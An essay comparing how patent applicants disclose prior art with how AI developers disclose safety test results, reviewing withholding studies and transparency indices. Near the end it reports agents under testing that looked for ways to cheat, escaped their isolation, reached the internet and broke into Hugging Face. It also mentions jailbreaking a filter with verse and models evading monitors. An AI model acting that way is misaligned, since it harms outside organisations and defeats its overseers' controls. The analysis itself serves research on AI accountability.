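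The change will still affect the statistics. If the drug company in the table cut its list from 95 documents to 45, the pooled examiner share would rise from 12.6 to 23.0 percent, even though the examiners had found no additional documents. The average of the three shares would rise only from 57.2 to 58.9 percent. A researcher who compared pooled figures for 2024 and 2026 might conclude that examiners had started searching harder.

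### What an examiner citation can mean

The article about the SUV with the heated steering wheel has an asterisk on the carmaker's patent. There are four possible reasons why the carmaker didn't list it:

- **It did not know the article existed.** It searched, but the search missed it.
- **It did not search.**
- **It thought the article was immaterial.** An engineer had read it, but saw no connection because the SUV has a hard top.
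- **It withheld the article.** Someone involved in the application knew that it mattered and kept quiet.

Only withholding clearly breaks the disclosure rule, but the asterisk looks the same in all four cases.

The examiner share therefore cannot show how honest applicants are. Suppose two companies' patents both have an average examiner share of 63 percent. One company never searches for prior art, while the other always searches, lists the harmless results and hides the rest. Counting examiner citations on more of their patents would not distinguish the two, because the count does not show what anyone at either company knew.

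A survey from 2000, described by Alcácer and Gittelman, provides a little more evidence. It asked inventors about the works their own patents cited. Less than a third had known a cited work well. Another third had learned of it only after completing the invention, for example while the patent was being drafted, and a third had never heard of it. Inventors are evidently often unaware of the works their patents cite, although those who learned of a document during drafting still had time to disclose it.

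If applicants left out patents only because they didn't know about them, examiners should mostly add patents that inventors would be unlikely to come across, such as old ones or ones from distant places and unrelated fields. Alcácer and Gittelman found instead that geography made almost no practical difference, and that the examiners' additions were closer to the new invention in technology and date than the applicants' own citations were. This doesn't by itself show that applicants were hiding their closest rivals' work.

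The dates could have a more innocent explanation. The USPTO began publishing pending applications only in November 2000. Before then, a rival's application normally stayed secret until it became a patent, so an applicant could not have found it by searching. Many of the patents in the study came from applications filed around that time. Secrecy is a weaker explanation for the closeness in technology, but examiners search within their technical specialties and may be good at finding near matches.

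Sampat's finding that applicants disclosed more for important inventions is some evidence against widespread withholding, because an applicant willing to hide documents would have most to gain when the patent is valuable. It isn't conclusive, since an applicant can list twenty harmless documents and leave out the one that matters. Researchers have tried to estimate withholding directly, but *Beyond the front page* (Verluise, Cristelli and colleagues, 2025) notes that the best-known attempt, by Lampe in 2012, is contested.

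Failing to search can also be deliberate. Alcácer and Gittelman suggest that inventors may have a reason to avoid learning about related inventions, because they must disclose only what they know. An AI developer has a similar reason to leave a test out of its framework if it would have to publish the result. When outsiders later find a problem, they can't tell from the finding alone whether the developer missed it, never looked, thought it trivial or hid it.

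### Errors in the labels

The labels are sometimes wrong about who supplied a document. Verluise and colleagues point out that a document the applicant supplied can be labeled as the examiner's once the examiner confirms that it is relevant. This makes applicants look less forthcoming than they were about the documents that matter most.

Other errors give applicants too much credit. Patent professionals told Alcácer and Gittelman that many of the foreign patents listed as applicant citations had probably come from foreign examiners, who found them while reviewing an international version of the application. The "applicant" label also covers documents that attorneys found without the inventor's knowledge. Verluise and colleagues report a survey of patent attorneys in which citations in a patent's main text were 19 to 44 percent more likely than applicant citations on the front page to come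 from the inventor.

Forty percent of patents have only examiner citations on the front page, but their applicants may still have used the main text to tell the examiner about several earlier patents. Applicants often discuss earlier patents when they describe their invention, without listing them on the disclosure form. Verluise and colleagues identified 49.5 million references to patents in the main text, and roughly three-quarters of those they could compare did not appear on the front page. That proportion is somewhat inflated because the data include applications that never became patents and so have no front-page citations.

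A Japanese study, *Applicant Prior Art Disclosure and Examination Performance* (Kadowaki, Nagaoka and Maeda, 2025), avoided part of this problem by comparing the documents applicants cited in about 1.8 million applications from 1997 to 2007 with those examiners later cited in their decisions. It separated documents cited only by the applicant, only by the examiner, and by both. The overlap shows how much of what the examiner needed was already in the application, which the US asterisk can't show.

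Before Japan began requiring disclosure in September 2002, applicants had already disclosed only 4.2 to 5.5 percent of the documents that examiners cited. Afterward, they had disclosed 7.6 to 8.2 percent. The share of applications that disclosed nothing changed much more, falling from 56 percent to 9.5 percent. Citing one document was normally enough to satisfy the new rule, and 46.1 percent of applicants cited exactly one. Japan's rule is much weaker than the American one, so these figures are weak evidence of how US applicants behave. But they show that a disclosure rule can get many more applicants to disclose something while giving reviewers only slightly more of what they need. Reviewers of AI models could use the same measure by checking how many of the problems that outsiders found were already in the developer's report.

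Even perfect labels would leave out the cases that matter most for judging honesty. If an applicant hides a document that would defeat its application and the examiner finds it, the applicant may abandon the application, and then no patent is printed with an asterisk next to that document. If the examiner doesn't find it, the patent issues without citing it.

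## Do patent applicants withhold prior art they know about?

An asterisk on a patent can't show what the applicant knew, but the applicant's other patents might, because a company that has already cited a document can't easily claim to be unaware of it. Lampe (2012), in *Strategic Citation*, concluded that US applicants withhold between 21 and 33 percent of relevant citations. Three other researchers later rejected that conclusion and found no evidence of withholding. They disagree largely about what an examiner citation proves, and anyone who tries to count omissions from AI developers' safety reports will face the same problem.

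### Lampe's estimate

Lampe treated a company as knowing about a document if one of its earlier patents had cited it. When a later patent from the same company cited that document, Lampe counted the citation as disclosed if the company had supplied it and as withheld if the examiner had, since the examiner evidently thought the document relevant and the company already knew of it.

As a simplified example, suppose a company's patents contain 100 citations to documents it had cited before, and examiners supplied 25 of them. The company's withholding rate would be 25 percent. Lampe's result of a fifth to a third is a share of citations rather than applicants, so a few companies could account for much of the withholding.

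Lampe's data cover 1963 to 2002, but only the patents from 2001 onward show who supplied each citation. A citation on an older patent still normally shows that the company came to know of the document, because companies are normally told about any document that an examiner cites against them.

The rate of withholding varied with the size of a company's patent portfolio and with indicators of a patent's value. Firms were also significantly less likely to withhold a citation when they applied for chemical and drug patents. Corsino, Mariani and Torrisi (2019), in *Firm strategic behavior and the measurement of knowledge flows with patent citations*, explain why an applicant acting strategically might behave this way. A large portfolio deters rivals from suing, so its owner has less to fear if one patent is weak. The owner of a valuable patent has more to lose in court, and so more reason to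 disclose. A single patent can protect a whole drug or chemical product, but losing one matters less in electronics, where a product may use many patented inventions and companies often hold patents to bargain with.

Careless applicants would produce much the same patterns, because companies also take more care over the patents they value. Portfolio size is an even weaker sign of deliberate withholding, because Lampe's method treats a company as knowing every document it has cited. For a company with 5,000 patents, that is a huge number of documents, including many that nobody still working there has read.

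Lampe checked three innocent explanations and reports that none of them explained the results. The inventors and attorneys on the later patent might not have been familiar with the document, some examiners might add more citations than others, and foreign inventors might be used to weaker disclosure rules. The check on familiarity matters most, because the duty to disclose binds individuals and depends on what they know. But all three checks concern the people involved, and the method's most serious problem is how the patent office records citations.

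### Why an examiner citation is weak evidence

If Lampe were right, many companies might hold patents that they obtained by fraud. Kuhn, Younge and Marco (2023) challenged this view in *Strategic Citation*, which shares its main title with Lampe's article. They argued that Lampe's design conflicts with legal standards and standard operating procedures, including how courts identify strategic withholding. Using more comprehensive data from 2002 to 2014, they found no evidence that applicants withhold citations.

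Most of the trouble comes from inferring that the company held back a citation because the examiner supplied it. Under the office's procedures, an examiner can end up supplying a citation even though the company hid nothing. A hypothetical family of related patents shows how.

Suppose the fictional carmaker had also listed an earlier patent on a sensor that detects an open roof when it applied for its patent on the automatic steering-wheel heater. By Lampe's test, the carmaker knows about the sensor patent from then on. It later files five more applications, all of which become patents.

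| Later application | What happened | Sensor patent on the front page | Lampe's method | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seat heater | Neither side cited anything new, so the examiner listed the documents from the original application | With an asterisk | Withheld | Not withheld |
| Windshield heater | The examiner cited the sensor patent before the carmaker had sent its disclosure form | With an asterisk | Withheld | Not withheld |
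| Roof motor | Another division filed the application, and nobody there knew of the sensor patent | With an asterisk | Withheld | Not withheld |
| Roof lock | The carmaker's attorney knew that the sensor patent defeated a claim and kept quiet, but the examiner found it | With an asterisk | Withheld | Withheld |
| Roof alarm | The attorney kept quiet again, and the examiner missed it | Absent | Not counted | Withheld |

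The seat heater application is a continuation, which relies on the description in the original application. In the rare case that nobody cites any prior art in a continuation, the office lists all the references from the original application for printing on the new patent, according to the examiners' manual as quoted in BlueIron's guide for applicants, *How are references handled in continuation applications?* (2024). The examiner draws up that list, so the sensor patent gets an asterisk even though the carmaker disclosed it years earlier.

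In the windshield heater case, the attorney had planned to list the sensor patent a week later, but under USPTO rules the examiner's citation had already satisfied the duty to disclose it. Even if the attorney's form had arrived first, the examiner could still have listed the patent, and it would have carried an asterisk.

If the carmaker itself listed the sensor patent in 12 other applications, Lampe's method would give it a withholding rate of 4 in 16, or 25 percent. That is within the published range, but the carmaker withheld only one of those four citations. The count also omits the roof alarm, the one case in which the deception worked.

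Lampe's method also fits poorly with the courts' test since the *Therasense* ruling, which generally counts only documents that would have led the office to refuse a claim. Lampe could count a citation as withheld only if the examiner knew about it when granting the patent. An applicant may have tried to hide some of these documents, and the examiner may have narrowed the claims after finding them, but they did not stop the office from granting the final claims. Courts applied broader tests during the period Lampe studied, which was before *Therasense*, but a document that the examiner found is still poor evidence that a company obtained its patent by fraud.

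An examiner citation doesn't show that a document threatened the patent either. According to BlueIron's *Citation of References*, examiners should generally cite pertinent prior art for printing on the patent even if they didn't think it defeated any claim. The company's earlier citation of a document isn't much better evidence, because the document may have little to do with the company's next invention. In a 2020 article, Kuhn and colleagues repeated several well-known economic studies and showed that general assumptions about what citations mean had misled researchers.

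Lampe's starting point is reasonable when two applications are closely related. ACC Docket warns that the law may treat an applicant as if it should have known of a document cited in a related application it also owns. The law firm Leydig's guide *when disclosing less can help you out* says that missing a document cited in an application's foreign counterpart can be an egregious error. But since *Therasense*, showing that applicants should have known a document was material has not been enough to prove that they meant to deceive the office. Across a large company's whole portfolio, an earlier citation is weak evidence of what any particular engineer or attorney knew.

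Kuhn and colleagues make the stronger case about the 21 to 33 percent, and Lampe does not appear to have published a reply, so that range is not a sound estimate of how often applicants withhold prior art. The later study did not find withholding, but that doesn't show it is rare, because when an applicant withholds prior art successfully, as with the roof alarm, there is no citation to count. Some applicants do deceive the office. A digest by the law firm Klarquist lists a 2017 decision in which a divided federal appeals court upheld a finding of inequitable conduct against the drug company Regeneron. Nobody has a good estimate of how common such cases are.

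A reviewer of AI safety reports could easily repeat Lampe's mistake. Suppose the system card for last year's model says that users got past its filter by writing requests in verse. Outsiders find the same weakness in this year's model, whose system card doesn't mention it. The developer may have hidden the weakness. Or it may have retested the filter and wrongly concluded that the weakness was fixed, or reported it to a regulator in confidence.

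### Asking the inventors

Other researchers have also found signs that applicants withhold documents. *The quest for expansive intellectual property rights* (Steensma, Chari and Heidl, 2015) found that inventors fail to disclose known relevant prior art more often as they gain experience with patents. Such failures were also more common at relatively small, poorly performing firms that relied on outside lawyers.

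The finding about experience suggests that inventors learn what they can get away with leaving out, although experienced inventors also have more old documents to keep track of. The finding about small firms is harder to reconcile with the idea that companies withhold documents because a large portfolio protects them. Corsino and colleagues also found that small firms disclosed less than large ones. Small firms in difficulty may have less to spend on disclosure.

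Corsino and colleagues had a survey that asked inventors what knowledge they had used, so they did not have to infer everything from citations. The survey covered a random sample of applications to the European Patent Office that were first filed between 2003 and 2005. The study used 12,619 of these applications, from 4,356 firms.

Inventors rated the importance of five outside sources of knowledge from 0 (not used) to 5 (very important). The sources were customers, users, suppliers, competitors, and consulting or contract research firms. The ratings totaled an average of 9.6 out of 25. The resulting patents cited an average of five patents belonging to other firms, of which applicants had supplied two.

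The researchers then ran two statistical models with the same explanatory factors, one to predict the knowledge score and the other to predict the number of citations. If a factor raised the knowledge score but not the number of citations, the citations left out some of that knowledge, which the study calls an error of omission. If it raised the number of citations but not the knowledge score, applicants were citing documents for a reason other than knowledge, which the study calls an error of commission.

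Both errors were common. Inventions that involved written collaboration agreements with other firms scored 2.2 points higher for outside knowledge, but their patents had about 0.2 fewer applicant citations. Knowledge that inventors gained at technical conferences did not show up in citations either.

Inventions with a US counterpart had 1.68 more applicant citations than those without one, an increase equal to 85 percent of the average, although their inventors reported no more outside knowledge. Corsino and colleagues attribute this to applicants' fear of the US penalty for deceiving the patent office. But part of the increase may arise because the researchers counted citations across all the versions of a patent filed in different countries, so a US application could add another list to the total.

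The most direct evidence on withholding comes from Corsino and colleagues, who compared patents that companies used commercially with blocking patents, which companies never used and had filed mainly to stop rivals from patenting something similar. In both groups, inventors who relied more on earlier patents also reported drawing more knowledge from other firms, by about the same amount. A one-standard-deviation increase in reliance on earlier patents went with 0.21 more applicant citations for the patents in use, but only 0.05 more for blocking patents, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. They conclude that blocking patents do not cite prior art even when earlier patents were an important source for the invention.

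That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The estimates come from 7,116 patents in use and 3,526 blocking patents. The published p-values imply that a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in six if the two groups were the same. Patents that companies left unused without any strong wish to block rivals fell in between, at 0.13, and that estimate was also indistinguishable from zero. If blocking were the main reason for leaving out prior art, these patents should look more like those in commercial use.

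There is better evidence that applicants disclose more when they expect litigation. Some companies kept unused patents so that they could credibly threaten to countersue anyone who sued them. These patents had 0.40 more applicant citations than unused patents without that purpose, a difference equal to 20 percent of the overall average. A patent is a better threat if its owner has already shown the examiner the documents that an opponent would use to challenge it.

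The survey has the advantage of detecting knowledge that an inventor used but nobody cited. The front page of the roof alarm patent doesn't mention the sensor patent, but an engineer might still say in a survey that competitors' patents had been important. Researchers could similarly ask AI developers' employees in confidence which problems had worried them before a launch, and then look for those problems in the system card.

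However, the survey did not ask inventors about particular documents. An inventor who rated earlier patents as very important may have read 50 of them, none of which threatened the final claims. An inventor who learned from a customer or a conference talk may have had no patent to cite. Corsino and colleagues also acknowledge that inventors' memories and judgments may be biased. The survey sampled European filings, where applicants risk less by withholding, although 71 percent of the applications had a US counterpart.

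### What a test of withholding must establish

A convincing test has to show that the applicant knew about a document, that the document was material, and that the applicant had an opportunity to disclose it but did not.

Proving that an applicant knew about prior art requires showing what somebody involved in the application knew and understood. That person need not be the inventor, since the law also attributes an attorney's knowledge to the applicant, as a federal court in Delaware noted in *Mobil Oil v. Advanced Environmental Recycling Tech* (1994). Emails, laboratory notebooks and testimony can be much stronger evidence of knowledge than a citation from another part of the company.

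Feng, in *Strategic Citations in Patents*, used machine learning to measure how similar the texts of patents are, as an alternative to relying on citations. This approach could help find close earlier patents that neither the applicant nor the examiner cited. But materiality depends on the particular claim, so an earlier patent can use very similar language without defeating the new claims. Similarity also doesn't show that the applicant had read the earlier patent.

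An applicant had the opportunity to disclose a document only if it learned of the document while disclosure was still possible and before the examiner put it on the record. A researcher therefore needs dates, which are in the application file but not on the patent's front page. *Classification as Search Infrastructure* (2026) dated applicant citations from the earliest form on which the applicant listed references. It dated examiner citations from the examiner's earliest list of references or, if the file had none, the earliest rejection letter. Someone with the same records for the carmaker could see that the examiner cited the sensor patent against the windshield heater before the carmaker sent its form.

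A document is omitted if it appears nowhere in what the applicant gave the office. A researcher who checks only the front page will miss documents that the applicant discussed in the main text or had already supplied in the original application.

An applicant can meet all four conditions by accident, for instance if a clerk loses the form. Courts therefore also require proof of intent, which Leydig describes as a deliberate decision to withhold a document the person knew was material. The accuser must prove intent by clear and convincing evidence, and until then the patent owner doesn't have to explain the omission.

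The same questions apply to the invented AI developer whose engineer found that its filter missed many dangerous requests in a rarely spoken language. The company knew about the failures and they were material, so whether it withheld them depends on timing. If the engineer's message arrived while the colleague was writing the system card, leaving the failures out was an omission, and whether it was deliberate depends on the colleague's reasons. If the message arrived the day after publication, the colleague withheld nothing from the original system card, but the company could withhold the failures from the next update.

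## What AI developers' reports include and leave out

US patents mark the citations that examiners added with an asterisk, but system cards have no equivalent. To find out how much of the public evidence about a model came from its developer, researchers have to gather the developer's documents and outsiders' studies separately and compare them. The teams that have tried this agree that developers leave out a lot. Like the patent counts, their counts can't show whether the developers knew about what was missing from their reports.

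### Developers' reports and outsiders' studies

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) offers the closest parallel to the split between applicant and examiner citations. It covers 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, and 248 sources that appeared after a release. Of the later sources, 211 came entirely from third parties and 17 entirely from developers. In the other 20, a developer tested its own model alongside its rivals' models.

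The researchers looked for seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups of people, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content. They scored each subject from 0 to 3, with slightly different rules for the two kinds of cost:

- 0: the report has nothing on the subject
- 1: a vague mention, such as "we check for bias"
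- 2: a concrete result, with little about how the developer got it
- 3: enough detail for a reader to understand the result and put it in context

Developers' reports scored 0.77 on average, compared with 2.64 for third parties' reports. In a statistical model, developers scored lower in all seven subjects. Their odds of a higher score were between about a ninth and a hundredth of third parties' odds, depending on the subject.

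These averages probably exaggerate the difference. A developer's release report scores zero on any of the seven subjects it omits. The researchers found third-party studies by searching for evaluations of each subject, so a study of bias entered the sample because it reported on bias. Third parties could hardly have averaged 2.64 if every bias study had also received zeros for privacy and labor. The paper searches also kept only peer-reviewed work, which usually has to explain its methods. The figures therefore show that outsiders who publish a test describe it well and that developers releasing a model usually say little about these subjects, but not that outsiders check most models. Third-party studies concentrated on well-known American and Chinese models, whereas a patent examiner searches for prior art on every application.

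Outsiders also can't fill some of the gaps. Only 8 percent of developers' reports included anything on data and moderation labor, and third parties added almost nothing, because only the developer knows how many people it hired, where, and on what terms.

The study leaves out much of what matters for catastrophic risk. The researchers excluded joint evaluations with bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute because those covered subjects like biological weapons, which were outside the study's scope. A system card with a hundred pages on cyberattacks and biology could therefore score close to zero. Anthropic averaged 0.51, OpenAI 0.74 and Google 1.30, but these numbers don't rank how well the three companies report dangerous abilities. The scores also measure only detail, so a report could get a 3 for a badly designed test.

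### Reporting that got worse

Reuel and colleagues found that developers' reporting on these subjects had declined, especially on environmental impact and bias. The average across all seven subjects fell from 1.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.28 for those released in the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 0.66 in the following quarter. Some quarters include only a few models, and developers release models at different times, so part of this change reflects which developers were in the sample.

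Following a single developer over time avoids that problem. Meta reported its bias tests in detail for OPT, an early open model, and for the first two generations of Llama, but mentioned such tests only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. Google's and Anthropic's reports followed similar trends.

The drop in environmental reporting is the most informative of these changes. Developers sometimes leave out privacy or labor because nobody has a reliable way to measure them. But several developers used to publish their models' energy use or emissions in detail, so they evidently know how, and difficulty is a poor explanation for why they stopped.

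*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of a Stanford-led scorecard, also found a decline. It scored 13 companies on whether they had disclosed each of 100 pieces of information. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. In the 2025 edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

The 2024 and 2025 averages are hard to compare because the researchers rewrote many of the indicators and added companies they had never scored before, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Comparing each company's two scores removes the effect of the added companies but not of the new indicators. Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. The new indicators could easily account for the smaller losses. They explain Meta's and Mistral's losses less convincingly, because Amazon was scored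 on the same indicators and lost far less.

In a few cases, companies also stopped disclosing information they had disclosed before. In 2024 the Israeli company AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it had used to train its model, and the estimated carbon emissions. In 2025 it disclosed none of these, though it was still one of the three most transparent companies.

Most of the 100 indicators cover matters such as training data, water use, the company's organization chart and its largest customers, rather than a model's risks or the safeguards against them. IBM's score of 95 therefore shows that it answers questions readily, but is very little evidence of how dangerous its models are. On the risk indicators, Wan and colleagues found that companies tend to publish some results with limited detail about their methods, often too little for an outsider to repeat the test. No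 company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. A model that has already seen a test's questions and answers can score highly without having the ability the test measures.

The index also provides some evidence on why companies leave information out. In 2023 its researchers relied on what companies had already published. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and the companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators. The companies already had this information or could get it within a few months, and they were willing to publish it once asked. Many omissions thus have a mundane explanation, as when patent applicants failed to cite their own earlier patents. But only seven of the 13 companies submitted reports for the 2025 edition, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation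 model developers* (2025). The researchers had to compile the other six, including those for Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI.

### Scores without settings

A published test result has limited use if nobody else can repeat it. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), which is separate from the EvalCards format, gathered about 102,000 results for 5,816 models into one database. The results came from 635 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule.

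The records for 96.5 percent of the distinct measurements lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test. Usually they lacked both the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and the maximum length of its answers. For tests of models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools, every record lacked the plan the model worked under and the limits on what it could do.

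Suppose a developer reports that its model refused 97 percent of dangerous requests, and a university laboratory finds 90 percent. Both results could be correct if the developer cut off each answer after 100 words and the laboratory allowed 2,000, because the model sometimes refused at first but complied later in the same answer. If neither published its length limit, a reader might suspect the developer of cheating or the laboratory of incompetence without good reason.

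Disagreements of this size are common where scores can be compared. In 181 cases, more than one organization reported the same measurement for the same model, and in 94 of these the scores differed by more than the project's 5 percent threshold. That count does not show whether the developers' scores were higher. The threshold also does not account for chance, so some of the differences may be noise.

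Such checks are rare because developers and outsiders seldom report results for the same model on the same benchmark. For 98.2 percent of the 49,865 combinations of model and benchmark, all the results came from one side or the other. In most of these cases the results came only from outsiders, so the figure does not mean that 98 percent of developers' claims go unchecked. Developers were the only source for 15.1 percent of results on multi-step tasks, 12.5 percent on general benchmarks and 0.8 percent on safety benchmarks. So outsiders, rather than developers, report most results on public safety benchmarks.

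Only 180 combinations, or 0.4 percent, had results from both a developer and an outsider. The Japanese patent researchers could compare what applicants disclosed with what examiners used across 1.8 million applications. This database provides very little data for making the same comparison for AI models.

In those 180 cases, outsiders had supplied only 16.6 percent of the basic settings and developers had supplied none. The figure for developers may be too low, because the database takes in results through automatic converters, copies of leaderboards and volunteers' contributions, and could easily miss a temperature setting that a developer gave in the appendix to a system card.

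### Nine Chinese developers

The starkest figures concern China. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) relays the results from a Reuters story about the firm's report:

| Safety information | Releases | Share |
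|---|---|---|
| Result tied to the specific model, at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| Result tied to the specific model, after launch | 22 | 2.6% |
| Some disclosure, but no result tied to the model | 13 | 1.5% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

The second and third rows were calculated by subtraction from Reuters' figures, and the third row's label is the most natural interpretation of the remainder. The late results are little use to anyone deciding whether to adopt a model on the day it is released. A developer that has published a model's weights can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

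This figure is pooled, like the one in the citation example that a single drug patent dominated. A company might release one model in ten sizes and publish safety results only for the largest. That would add one result and nine gaps to the count, even though the company had tested the version most likely to be dangerous. The period also begins in 2021, when few developers anywhere published safety results. The 3.6 percent may therefore understate how much is known about the Chinese models that people use most. Because the count covers only Chinese companies, it can't show how much worse they are than American ones.

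The count also can't show how many of the 857 models went untested, because, as China Economic Review notes, the companies could have run tests privately. Commentators sometimes infer more from missing results. After DeepSeek released its v3.2 model, *The problem with DeepSeek*, an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer, said that the company did not appear to have tested the model's safety before release. The evidence supports little more than "did not appear". DeepSeek has published some results on sensitive content for other models, so it has run at least some tests of this kind.

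### Reporting the best of many tests

A developer can mislead readers with accurate numbers by running many tests and reporting only the best result. A clear public example comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site ranks models by these votes, and developers advertise high ranks. It allowed some developers to test many variants privately and choose which scores to make public. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 variants this way before it released Llama 4.

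Every test score contains some luck. If *n* equally good models each get a score with the same true average and a typical random error of σ points, and the errors follow a bell curve, then on average

best score = true average + *c* × σ

where *c* depends only on the number of models. It is 0 for one model, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.00 for 27. If the typical error is 10 points, the best of 27 identical models will beat its own true score by about 20 points, and a developer that publishes only that score will gain 20 points from luck alone.

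The same thing can happen with a safety test. Suppose a developer builds several versions of a filter for dangerous requests, each with a true miss rate of 2 percent. The developer tests each version on its own random set of 500 requests and publishes the lowest measured rate.

| Versions tested | Requests missed by the best version, on average | Published miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 2.0% |
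| 5 | 6.5 | 1.3% |
| 10 | 5.5 | 1.1% |
| 27 | 4.3 | 0.9% |

With 27 versions, the filter looks more than twice as good as it is. Larger tests reduce this exaggeration, but with 5,000 requests per version, the best of the 27 would still have shown a miss rate of about 1.6 percent.

Real variants differ in quality, so picking the best one is often sensible. If the variants' true scores vary as much as the luck does, about half of the winner's lead over the average will be real, and the developer will have released a better model. It is a mistake, though, to publish the winning score as if it were a fresh measurement. The developer could test the winner again on new requests, which would remove the effect of luck on average. Without further testing, it could also report how many versions it had tried, so that readers could make the correction themselves.

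The arithmetic also applies to a developer that runs one model on 27 safety tests, or tries several wordings of the test questions, and reports only the most flattering result. The patent record has no good equivalent, because an applicant can't make a document look more harmless by rereading it.

### Models that only the developer uses

Outsiders can at least test a released model, but usually not one that a company is still using only internally, perhaps to write the code that trains the next model. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) covers models that developers use for such work, whether or not the public can use them too. If one of these models had a hidden fault, it might insert vulnerabilities into the company's software or corrupt the training data for its successors.

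Developers have disclosed a few things about this work. OpenAI has said that its researchers used its coding system, Codex, to monitor and debug the training of new Codex models. Anthropic has said that its Mythos model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". Anthropic also published detailed test results for Mythos before releasing the model, and reported that its staff became about four times as productive, on average, with a preview version.

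So the public knows that these models do important work. The statements don't tell a reader how closely anyone supervises it. Charnock and colleagues list what they would like developers to disclose, including:

- how long the models typically run without a person steering them
- what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews
- whether the company has tried to make a model fool its own monitoring
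- roughly how many employees can use the models, and how senior they are

Current rules leave developers a lot of discretion over these questions. The EU's code calls for a description of how a model has been used in development. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither the code nor California's rule on confidential summaries specifies which facts to include, so a company could comply with a few general paragraphs.

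### Reasons for leaving things out

Charnock and colleagues discuss several objections developers could raise to telling the public more. Details about safeguards could help attackers get around them and help a model trying to evade its monitors. Information on how a company divides its computing power could alert rivals to a new training run months before the product appears, or push them to speed up their own work. Regularly running difficult tests on internal models takes money and skilled staff.

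These are good reasons to withhold some details, but most of them don't justify disclosing nothing. A company can describe a safeguard in general terms and give the specifics to a regulator or a trusted auditor. It can publish proportions instead of totals, or delay publication until the product is out. To limit the burden, Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting test scores after each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. They concede that they can't fully answer the objection that the facts might be embarrassing. Summaries may spare a company some bad publicity, but a regulator that reads the full version may still dislike what it finds.

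Fear of embarrassment seems to have a good deal of influence on what developers report. In September 2025, Reuel, Ghosh and their coauthors interviewed ten people who worked for model developers, under a promise of anonymity. One, from a for-profit developer, said that given the political climate, bias was "something we downplay". Another said companies had stopped reporting on the environment because they didn't want to look bad. A third described the lack of good tests for most social impacts, and someone at a nonprofit said their organization lacked the research staff. One interviewee said tests often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

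Ten interviews is a small sample, and these were about social impacts, where a published result is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon. People who work on biological risks might have talked much more about security. Trade secrecy may also partly explain why developers say little about energy use, since a rival could use the figure to estimate a company's computing. Still, the explanations people gave in confidence were mostly about reputation, staff and money.

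Security may be a reason to hide how a test worked or which requests got past a filter, but it is seldom a reason to hide that the test took place. Readers can use this distinction to check any claim of secrecy. The statement "We tested the filter in 40 languages, found weaknesses in some, and gave the details to the regulator" would help an attacker a little, by suggesting that other languages are worth trying, but it would help an honest reader much more.

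### Tested, untested or unknown

When a report leaves something out, the developer may have run the test and withheld the result, run it and reported only part of the result, or never run it. The public evidence is often not enough to tell which, and in those cases the right label is "unknown".

| Example | What the public can see | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of the Llama 4 variants that Meta tested but did not list | Outside researchers counted the variants | Tested and withheld |
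| Bias tests for Meta's most recent model in the social impacts study | Vague mentions of the tests | Tested and partly reported |
| Benchmark scores without temperature or length limits | The score alone | Tested and partly reported |
| Anthropic's Mythos before its release | Test results and general remarks on internal use | Tested and partly reported |
| Social impact tests that developers lacked staff or a business reason to run | Anonymous interviews, with no models named | Never tested |
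| 813 Chinese releases | No safety disclosure | Unknown |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | No safety test reported before release | Unknown |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | No adequate disclosure by any of 13 companies | Unknown |

OpenAI's missing loss-of-control ratings also belong under "unknown", since the company may have made the assessment without publishing it.

Showing that a developer never tested for a problem is nearly as hard as showing that it tested and withheld the results, because companies seldom say that they didn't look. The only evidence here that a developer never tested comes from people whose employers nobody can identify. A zero on the social impacts scale is ambiguous in the same way as an asterisk on a patent. The developer may have found serious problems, found nothing, or never considered the question.

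Only Meta's unlisted scores fit the first label, and it is doubtful that they pass all four parts of the previous section's test for withholding. Meta knew the scores and could have published them, but didn't. However, the scores measured how much people liked a chatbot's answers, so they were material to Meta's claim to a high rank but had little to do with whether the model was safe. The large counts include no confirmed case of a developer finding a serious danger and hiding it.

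That is weak evidence that such cases are rare. Meta's variants came to light because they answered questions on a public website, where outsiders could collect the answers. Safety tests normally run on the company's own computers, so a researcher who counts reports cannot know about results left out of them.

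## AI incidents that outsiders made public first

Outsiders can sometimes see failures in a developer's private tests. In 2026, agents that OpenAI was training or testing left traces on other organizations' websites. (An agent is a model that works through a long task by itself, using software tools.) Hugging Face announced a break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Independent researchers later found that OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German wiki. In both cases, readers can compare what the developer said about its models with what other people found.

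### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several models could break into software. It had turned off some of the safeguards its products have, but meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. Many of the tasks turned out to be impossible. Agents looking for a way to cheat found each other, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13.

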